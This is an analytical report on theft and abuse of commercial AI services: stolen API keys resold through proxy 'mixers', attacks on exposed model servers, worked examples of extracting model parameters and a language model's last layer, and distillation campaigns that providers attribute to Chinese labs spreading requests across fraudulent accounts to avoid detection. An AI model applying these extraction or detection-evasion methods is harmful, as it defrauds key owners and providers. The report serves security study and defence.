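Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it by role. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them to users, often with different levels of service and payment. Many of the users' images were sexual and depicted celebrities without their consent. Three of the users Microsoft sued did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules, and it sued them over the unauthorised access alone.

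The four named defendants are Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's diagram of the group places Yuen, by his alias, among the creators and the other three among the providers. Microsoft also alleges that Yuen adapted the proxy to work with Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. If so, the group could use more than one company's cloud, and Microsoft could stop only the part that used its own service.

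Microsoft is less certain how the group obtained the keys. Its blog post describes credentials scraped from public sources. In the complaint, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the defendants got all of the keys, but that they appear to have stolen keys systematically from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

In its complaint, Microsoft accuses the defendants of unauthorised access to computers, evading technical protections on copyrighted software, misuse of its trademark, and racketeering. It also makes two claims under Virginia law, one for interfering with its customers' contracts. For each of the two copyright claims, Microsoft asks for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 per violation. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, for which the per-violation amounts would total $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

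The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Members then began to blame one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to accuse fellow members. One of them described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious motive to exaggerate somebody else's role.

Microsoft had cancelled and replaced the stolen keys before the seizure. It states that the defendants would otherwise have kept using them beyond September 2024. The lawsuit targeted the tools and the people, who could have started again with new keys. By the time of the amended complaint, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the US and other countries. It had also dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution.

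### LLM mixers and Jet Night

By late 2026, Google's analysts described a larger market in which groups specialised. Some broke into companies' cloud accounts, while others ran "LLM mixers", reseller proxies that pool keys stolen from several victims and sell subscriptions. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups divide the work this way. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists that his team had seen only a handful of incidents at the start of the year, according to Infor.pl.

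This arrangement lets intruders make money without finding subscribers and resellers run a service without breaking into anything. It also complicates the victim's response, because revoking a key cuts off the reseller, but the intruder who supplied it may still be inside the cloud account and able to sell another.

Jet Night, one of the mixers, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and claimed to offer the most advanced models. Google says a comparable legal subscription costs between $100 and $250. A supplier who provided Jet Night with stolen keys made the 500,000 calls that cost one victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call.

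At $2 a call, Jet Night's monthly fee would pay for only 30 calls, or about one a day. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the victim's bill.

Google concludes from the price difference that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The difference between $60 and $100 is weak evidence by itself, because a reseller might also split one legal subscription among several buyers or sign up for free trials. The victim's bill is much stronger evidence, since it connects the service to a particular set of stolen keys. Jet Night also used its Telegram channel to announce several outages, which Google thinks probably happened when victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

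Another resale service, newapi.pro, used up a victim's quotas to serve its paying customers. According to Help Net Security, the attacker had registered a web address that resembled that of one of the victim's internal computers and sent the traffic through it. An employee who glanced at the connection logs could have mistaken the address for one of the company's own.

Attackers sometimes build the resale system inside the victim's cloud. In one of Google's cases, the attacker set up public proxies there and offered several companies' models under the name D1337-KAIROS, according to TechRadar. In the case that began with an exposed GitHub access token, the intruder installed the gateway LiteLLM on the victim's cloud and opened it to the internet. The intruder also requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and started several large machines, which ITmedia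 reports kept running at the victim's expense. Victims therefore have to look for unfamiliar machines and public services as well as unexpected calls to models.

### Prices for accounts and access

Reported discounts vary widely. Jet Night's price was 40% to 76% below Google's range for a legal subscription. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. The 97% discount applies only to the cheapest offer, however, and a very cheap account may stop working within days or never work at all.

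Google reported in September 2026 that the average price of AI accounts on the underground forums it watches had more than doubled that year. ITmedia adds that the numbers of buyers and sellers had both risen sharply. Buyers mainly wanted Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin.

Resellers can offer large discounts even when account prices are higher, because a reseller who buys one company account can spread its cost over many subscribers and charge each of them far less than the provider would. Collier said that personal accounts sell for little on criminal forums and company accounts sell for more. The average price could therefore have risen partly because sellers were offering more company accounts, even if the price of each type had changed less.

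These prices show that an account with a high spending limit is worth more to a reseller, so companies can reduce both the possible loss and the account's resale value by lowering the limit.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Attackers can also sell access without stealing a key if they find a model server left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report for the AI security company Pillar Security, describes one such campaign. The researchers used honeypots, which are decoy computers that imitate exposed AI systems and record what visitors do. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

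Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three stages. First, scanners look for exposed AI servers, with help from search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices. Computers linked to a website called silver.inc then test whether the servers work. Finally, silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. Attacks began within hours after a server appeared in the scan results.

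Pillar's researchers connected the operation to someone using the alias "Hecker". Their evidence includes a greeting on silver.inc's control panel and technical settings that silver.inc shared with another site. This is reasonable evidence that the same person or group ran both sites, but it does not establish who they are.

The 35,000 sessions were recorded on decoys, which have no real customers or bills, and one attacker can open many sessions, so the total is not a count of victims. It also depends on how many decoys the researchers ran and how easy they were to find. The daily rate is uncertain too, because Techzine gives an average of 972 sessions a day, but Pillar Security describes the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875.

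Pillar attributes the sessions to several attackers, not just silver.inc. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against MCP servers. Those attackers seemed to be looking for a way into companies' internal systems rather than for models to resell.

The decoys are more useful for showing how attackers behave. If a company briefly opens a model server for testing, the first attacks may arrive the same day. Requiring a login before the server goes online would block these attacks, but not an attacker with a stolen credential. Decoys that imitate open servers reveal very little about the trade in stolen keys.

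### What victims have paid

Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the largest bills in cases from Google's Mandiant reached $1 million. The companies were in finance, retail, technology and transport, and worked in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Because these were the highest bills, they do not show what a typical victim pays.

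Smaller key owners may struggle to pay even a much smaller bill. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports the Reddit user's unconfirmed $82,314 in charges, which equalled about 38 years of that account's normal spending. TechRadar's *Google API keys give attackers unauthorized Gemini AI access* cites a $15,000 bill that reportedly destroyed a solo developer's startup.

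Some attackers may only want to run up the key owner's bill. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting" and distinguishes it from LLMjacking, in which the attacker wants to use or sell the model's answers. The two can be hard to tell apart from an invoice because both can produce the same charges. The prompts would be better evidence, if the key owner has kept them, because a reseller's customers ask for things they want, while a cost harvester only needs long or numerous requests.

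Traffic often arrives in short bursts. In July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 Bedrock requests in three hours, out of about 85,000 over several months. A monthly invoice would come too late to limit the damage, and even a daily review might come after most of the requests. The provider's own limits can take effect sooner, as they did after two minutes in CrowdStrike's case.

Low-volume use can continue for much longer. Morin told IT Brew that an attacker who doesn't automate very heavy use might "fly under the radar". A reseller with a large pool of keys could send a small share of its traffic through each one. Each key's owner would then pay only a little more than usual and might never report a theft.

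## What can be copied from a model's answers

How much a model's answers reveal depends on the model and on what else the provider returns. An outsider can calculate every parameter of a very simple model. Researchers have recovered one layer of some large language models, and distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities.

### Exact copies of simple models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a smaller machine-learning service. They had trained these models themselves, so no customer lost anything. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

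Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability p that an applicant will repay a loan. It uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, so it has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a constant, b:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

An attacker who receives p can reverse the conversion:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂ and can calculate the right-hand side, so each answer gives one linear equation with three unknowns. Three suitable queries are enough to find them:

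| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The first equation gives b = −1, and the other two then give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now work out the lender's answer for any applicant without another query. For inputs of (1, 1), the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so p is 0.5.

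Each query has to add new information. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the answer would have given 2w₁ + b = 3. That equation already follows from the first two, so w₂ would have remained unknown.

A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so an attacker needs d + 1 suitable queries. In the team's tests on logistic regression with two possible outcomes, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service at the time. The cost does not depend on how much data the owner used to train the model, so a customer could copy a model that was expensive to train for a few cents.

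Tramèr and colleagues also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. The equations relating its parameters to its answers can't be solved directly, so they searched for parameters that fitted the answers. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. Copying was harder but still possible when a model returned only the predicted category, without a probability. For some models, it took up to 100 times as many queries.

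### One layer of a language model

Nobody has published a way to copy a whole commercial language model like this. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains that earlier methods fail partly because language models take tokens as inputs, rather than numbers that an attacker can vary smoothly. The models are also far larger and more complicated than any network researchers had copied exactly. Carlini's team recovered only the last layer, which has a simpler structure than the rest.

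Before a language model produces a token, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × hidden vector

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

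A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters. Its W has two weights for each token: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. The attacker sees only the scores in the last column:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

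The third set of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give some mixture of the first two sets, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. An attacker who keeps collecting scores and never finds a third independent set learns that the hidden size is two.

The scores reveal W less completely. The attacker could guess that the first two hidden vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights would then be (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 5) for D. These weights are wrong, but they fit the first two sets of scores, and they fit the third if the attacker assumes a hidden vector of (2, 1). More scores of the same kind would not show which weights are real. The attacker has therefore recovered the layer "up to a linear transformation", meaning that multiplying the recovered weights by one unknown two-by-two table of numbers would give the true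 ones.

In a real model, rounding errors blur the pattern. The team used singular value decomposition, a standard method for separating the main directions in a table of numbers from noise, and counted the directions that stood out. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method needed slightly more than 2,048 complete lists of scores and gave an estimate of 2,047.

Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores. Some returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the few most likely tokens and also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two features, the team could work out the missing scores. OpenAI allowed tests on five models and confirmed that the hidden sizes were correct:

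| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost to find the size | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, it did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. It estimated a hidden size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost at under $1,000.

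Carlini's team notified the affected providers in December 2023, according to its companion post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack did not work on its API. An attacker can still infer scores from logit bias alone, but the team found that the attack was about ten times cheaper with both features.

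The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, less than 2% of the total. The same calculation fails on the layers beneath it because they include non-linear steps, so their results are not simple mixtures of one another. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to overcome this, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

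Later work has refined the method without removing that obstacle. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses the way models rescale their hidden vectors to narrow the uncertainty about the last layer to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). The paper also shows how an outsider might detect an unusually narrow layer further down, but this reveals the layer's width, not its weights.

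Finlayson and colleagues suggest that score patterns also have a legitimate use, as a signature customers could use to check which model an API is running. This could help a customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model, provided the service returns log-probabilities.

### Training on sampled answers

In distillation, a developer queries one model, the teacher, and adjusts the weights of another, the student, until it tends to give the same answers.

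The developer usually has only the text of each answer. Training goes through it token by token and checks how likely the student was to choose the teacher's token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × [ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(y_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and q(y₁) is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token. If an answer has two tokens and the student gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is about 1.04. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.46.

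With the teacher's full probabilities, the developer can use a richer loss at each position:

loss = −[p(1) ln q(1) + p(2) ln q(2) + … + p(V) ln q(V)]

The sum covers all V tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the teacher's probability for each one. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "sunny", 30% to "cloudy" and 10% to "wet". A sampled answer might show only "sunny", while the full probabilities also show that "cloudy" was reasonable and "wet" less likely. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal, so a copier without the probabilities can learn much the same thing by collecting more answers.

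The word distillation originally meant this matching of probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, a newsletter by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, argues that commercial APIs don't return enough information for it. An API may return probabilities for a few alternative tokens, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering one complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 calls, or about 800 once an attacker had mapped the model's range of outputs. Either number would be impractical for a copier training on billions of tokens.

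### Reasoning, tool use and grading

A short answer gives a student little to learn from. If the answer to an arithmetic problem is "48", the loss covers only a token or two, and the answer doesn't show how the teacher reached it. A worked solution may contain hundreds of tokens, and training on it pushes the student towards each intermediate step. This makes protected reasoning, the working that providers withhold from users, attractive to copiers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, based on published Chinese papers, describes step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive ability to build and the most valuable to obtain through distillation.

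Records of tool use contain decisions that a final answer leaves out, including which tool the teacher chose, what it sent to the tool and what it did when something failed. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any other model at this kind of work, which made it a more useful teacher than earlier versions of Claude. He expected other models to catch up within months, which would give copiers more teachers to choose from.

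A copier can also ask a stronger model to score the student's own answers against a list of criteria. The copier can then use the scores for reinforcement learning, which makes the student more likely to produce answers that score well. Even a single number gives the student feedback on its own work, which an answer written by another model cannot provide. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way, and says copiers have also tried to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

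In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest models helps much, because he considers model graders unreliable in reinforcement learning and the best models too expensive to use for it. He expects larger benefits earlier in training, when a developer shows the student model examples of good reasoning. A set of these examples typically has around a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than the answers.

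### How much ability passes to the student

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on final answers with training on reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on output from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems:

| Training data | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH |
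|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, training the student on reasoning raised its score by about 50 percentage points over training on final answers alone. On MATH, the gain was at most about 5 points, and less than 1 with Gemini's reasoning. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, but summaries still helped, so a provider that shows only summaries limits what a copier can learn but doesn't prevent copying entirely.

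The GSM8K gain may overstate how much new mathematics the training taught, because the starting scores were very low. A model that gets fewer than 1% of school problems right may not be writing out its steps at all, so training on reasoning may have mainly taught it to work through a problem before answering. That would also fit the much smaller gain on MATH, where writing out the steps is less likely to be enough.

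A student model may need few examples to learn a narrow skill. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which about 1,000 high-quality reasoning examples greatly improved a student's mathematics. It also reports that mixing full reasoning examples with shorter ones that give only the final answer can teach the student to use fewer tokens on each problem.

Training a student model on more of the teacher's answers does not always produce a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four extraction methods with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, the student's ability stayed about the same with one method, improved slightly with another and fell with the other two. The sharpest fall came between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At the largest budget, even the two students that had kept their ability wrote worse text, which resembled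 the teacher's less closely.

*ReAD* (2026) found that distilling a single ability changed the student's performance on others, and that extra training tokens brought smaller gains and sometimes harmed other skills. It is also hard to predict which model will make the best teacher. According to Lambert, teams that publish their training methods have struggled to benefit from the strongest models and have often found that a smaller one teaches better.

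The number of stolen answers is therefore a weak measure of what a copier gained. A thousand good examples may be enough to improve a small model's arithmetic, while a much larger collection may do little for a model that already has the skill. The benchmark's limit of 10,000 queries is also far below the millions of exchanges in the campaigns that providers allege, so it cannot show what a laboratory with that much data and a skilled training team could achieve.

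### The dispute over rivals' progress

American officials make the strongest claim about distillation's importance. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of development at six Chinese companies and says it greatly reduces their costs and development time. Anthropic makes a more limited claim, that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

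The best argument for a large effect is that Chinese developers stay close to the leading models despite having less computing power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says export controls have left them with a large and growing shortage of it, and lists adversarial distillation among the ways they try to compensate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds no reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to discover new techniques faster than those with more. Yet Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and training on closed models' answers would help explain the small gap.

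Distillation can save a developer computing power because the teacher's provider has already trained the model and runs it for each request. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the traffic Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. His team used about 20 billion tokens of similar examples to train its Olmo 3 model. He thinks the roughly 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect.

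Sceptics reply that the largest improvements now come later in training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that another model's answers mainly give a student model a starting point, and that the later gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Another model's answers are a poor substitute for this practice because they don't show which of the student's own habits succeed or fail. A developer still has to build varied problems, reliable checks and training software. The writer has an interest in the dispute, since Zyphra also trains on other models' output.

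The sceptics' best evidence comes from DeepSeek's original R1 paper. The company trained one version of its reasoning model using only reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples. The Zyphra writer concedes that this version was less efficient to train and somewhat erratic, but it shows that a laboratory can develop reasoning in a model without copying a teacher's. However, *NaturalThoughts* cites research suggesting that a teacher's examples can give a student new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning alone does not. If that is right, a good starting point could affect how far the later training gets as well as how quickly it begins.

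The official advisory does little to settle the question because it doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved any model. Some of its dates also conflict. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models, but they don't say so.

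Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, became the main test case. The White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The advisory later repeated the claim. Dir.bg's *Разследване* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable had been public only since 1 July, and that two weeks was too short to collect enough answers, train a model and release it. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. The timing is a strong argument against Fable as the main explanation, unless Moonshot had access before the public release, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

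K3's answers are suggestive evidence that it was trained on other models' output. The Insider reports that an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. Lambert explains that models can pick up such phrases when they train on another model's output. But Claude's answers also appear on public websites, so K3 could have picked up some of them without Moonshot querying Claude. Researchers also found that K3's output resembled hidden reasoning from Claude and GPT models on some prompts, but they warned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

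*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites other experts who objected to the lack of published evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can give a model a new design and still train it partly on another model's answers.

American developers borrow from other models too. Elon Musk said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. This differs from adversarial distillation because the Chinese companies chose to release those models, but it makes either side's progress harder to treat as entirely home-grown.

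The clearest way to measure the effect of the disputed answers would be to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with them and one without, but only the accused companies could easily do this. A lasting loss of access to American models would be a rougher test. If distillation is the core of these companies' work, their progress should slow sharply and stay slow. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

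## What providers saw in disclosed extraction campaigns

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published reports in 2026 of attempts to copy their models. Google counts prompts, Anthropic counts exchanges (a request and its answer), and OpenAI counts only the requests that matched a suspicious pattern on two days in July, so the totals are a poor way to rank the campaigns by size. They are more useful alongside the number of accounts involved, because operators usually spread their requests over hundreds or thousands of accounts.

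### The accusations of February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google thinks the operators wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems spotted the campaign as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. By September, Google was reporting campaigns of more than 100 million prompts.

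Google doesn't name the operators of the February campaign or say how many accounts they used. It attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups that it tracks. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* adds "yes, you read that right" when it reports that Google is complaining about data theft, apparently because AI developers have also trained on other people's work. That is a fair criticism of Google's position, but it has no bearing on whether the campaign took place.

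OpenAI made its own accusation that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as complaining of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of them:

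| Company | Exchanges | What it targeted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that operate a computer | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
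| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The three companies organised their traffic differently. DeepSeek's accounts followed identical patterns, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks this was load balancing, dividing work among accounts to get more of it through and keep any single account from standing out. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made it harder to recognise the accounts as part of one campaign.

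Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary developers also often switch to a new model on its first day, so the fast switch is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when combined with the campaign's 13 million exchanges on a narrow set of skills and timing that matched MiniMax's release plans.

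Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating corporate law. In its post, Anthropic accused them only of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so any use of Claude by the three companies would have broken its rules. A fraudulent account is therefore good evidence of forbidden access, but someone has to examine its requests to tell whether it was collecting training data.

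The post gives no dates for the three campaigns and includes no response from the companies.

### Customers who received another company's model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. Anthropic gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
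| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Ranking the campaigns by total exchanges is misleading because they ran for such different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks averaged about 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's larger total over three months averaged about 250,000 a day. DeepSeek's new total is also about 80 times its February figure. Nathan Lambert considered the February figure too small to affect a model much, but that judgement doesn't apply to the new total.

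According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and gave them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The great majority of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models.

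Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. The relay would then have given customers a stronger model's answers while also supplying Moonshot with training data. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the 300,000 requests Moonshot saved, so the number of training examples is unclear. The relay was small compared with the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for May to July.

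Relayed requests are harder to recognise than the repetitive prompts Anthropic described in February. They came from real people doing unrelated tasks, so their subjects and wording would vary as much as those in any company's customer traffic.

DeepSeek allegedly did something similar, tagging users whose requests showed signs of outside coding tools such as OpenCode and sending some of those users' requests to Claude. Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Its evidence is that most of the activity on Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies commonly offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi would have had the most sessions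 to process at the end of the trial whatever its reason for offering it.

Two other cases involve other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought records of such conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller proxy that doesn't disclose its connection to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built the service to collect exchanges for training. The absence of MiniMax's own models suggests this purpose, but a reseller would also have a commercial reason to sell Claude in a country where people cannot otherwise buy it.

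Request logs tell a provider less when a proxy's operator sells users' conversations. The provider may see thousands of ordinary users and never learn of the sale. Anthropic could see more of SenseTime's work because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began at a low volume in the first week of July. Activity rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI recorded more than 4,000 users sending 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

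OpenAI also found related prompts across a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users. Press accounts differ on what this number means. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes the number of suspicious users as climbing to 15,000 by 28 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI identified the larger cluster through further investigation. On that account, many of these users may have been active before the peak, but OpenAI hadn't connected them yet. The number would then reflect OpenAI's wider search rather than the campaign's growth.

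According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI says the 16,000 requests were "not necessarily successful". The article also notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models involved or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Operators in several of these campaigns tried to recover protected reasoning, and providers have since closed related flaws that independent researchers reported to them.

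OpenAI's figures are much smaller than Anthropic's, but they count only requests that fitted one pattern at the peak, and the same users may have sent many other requests. Anthropic's totals include all the exchanges it attributes to a company's distillation over weeks or months.

### How much each account sent

Dividing the requests by the accounts gives the average for each account:

average = requests ÷ accounts

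For the February campaigns, that is 16,000,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 667 exchanges per account. The same calculation gives much lower averages for Moonshot's relay and for OpenAI's two peak days:

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts or users | Average per account | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 | Not given |
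| Moonshot's relay to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | 10 days |
| Peak of the OpenAI campaign | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Under 4 | 2 days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | 20 days |
| Alibaba at its busiest | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | 1 day |

The average account in Moonshot's relay sent between five and six requests a day, and someone who uses a chatbot at work could easily send more. At OpenAI, the average user sent fewer than two matching requests a day. An analyst who opened one of these accounts at random might see nothing unusual in its request volume.

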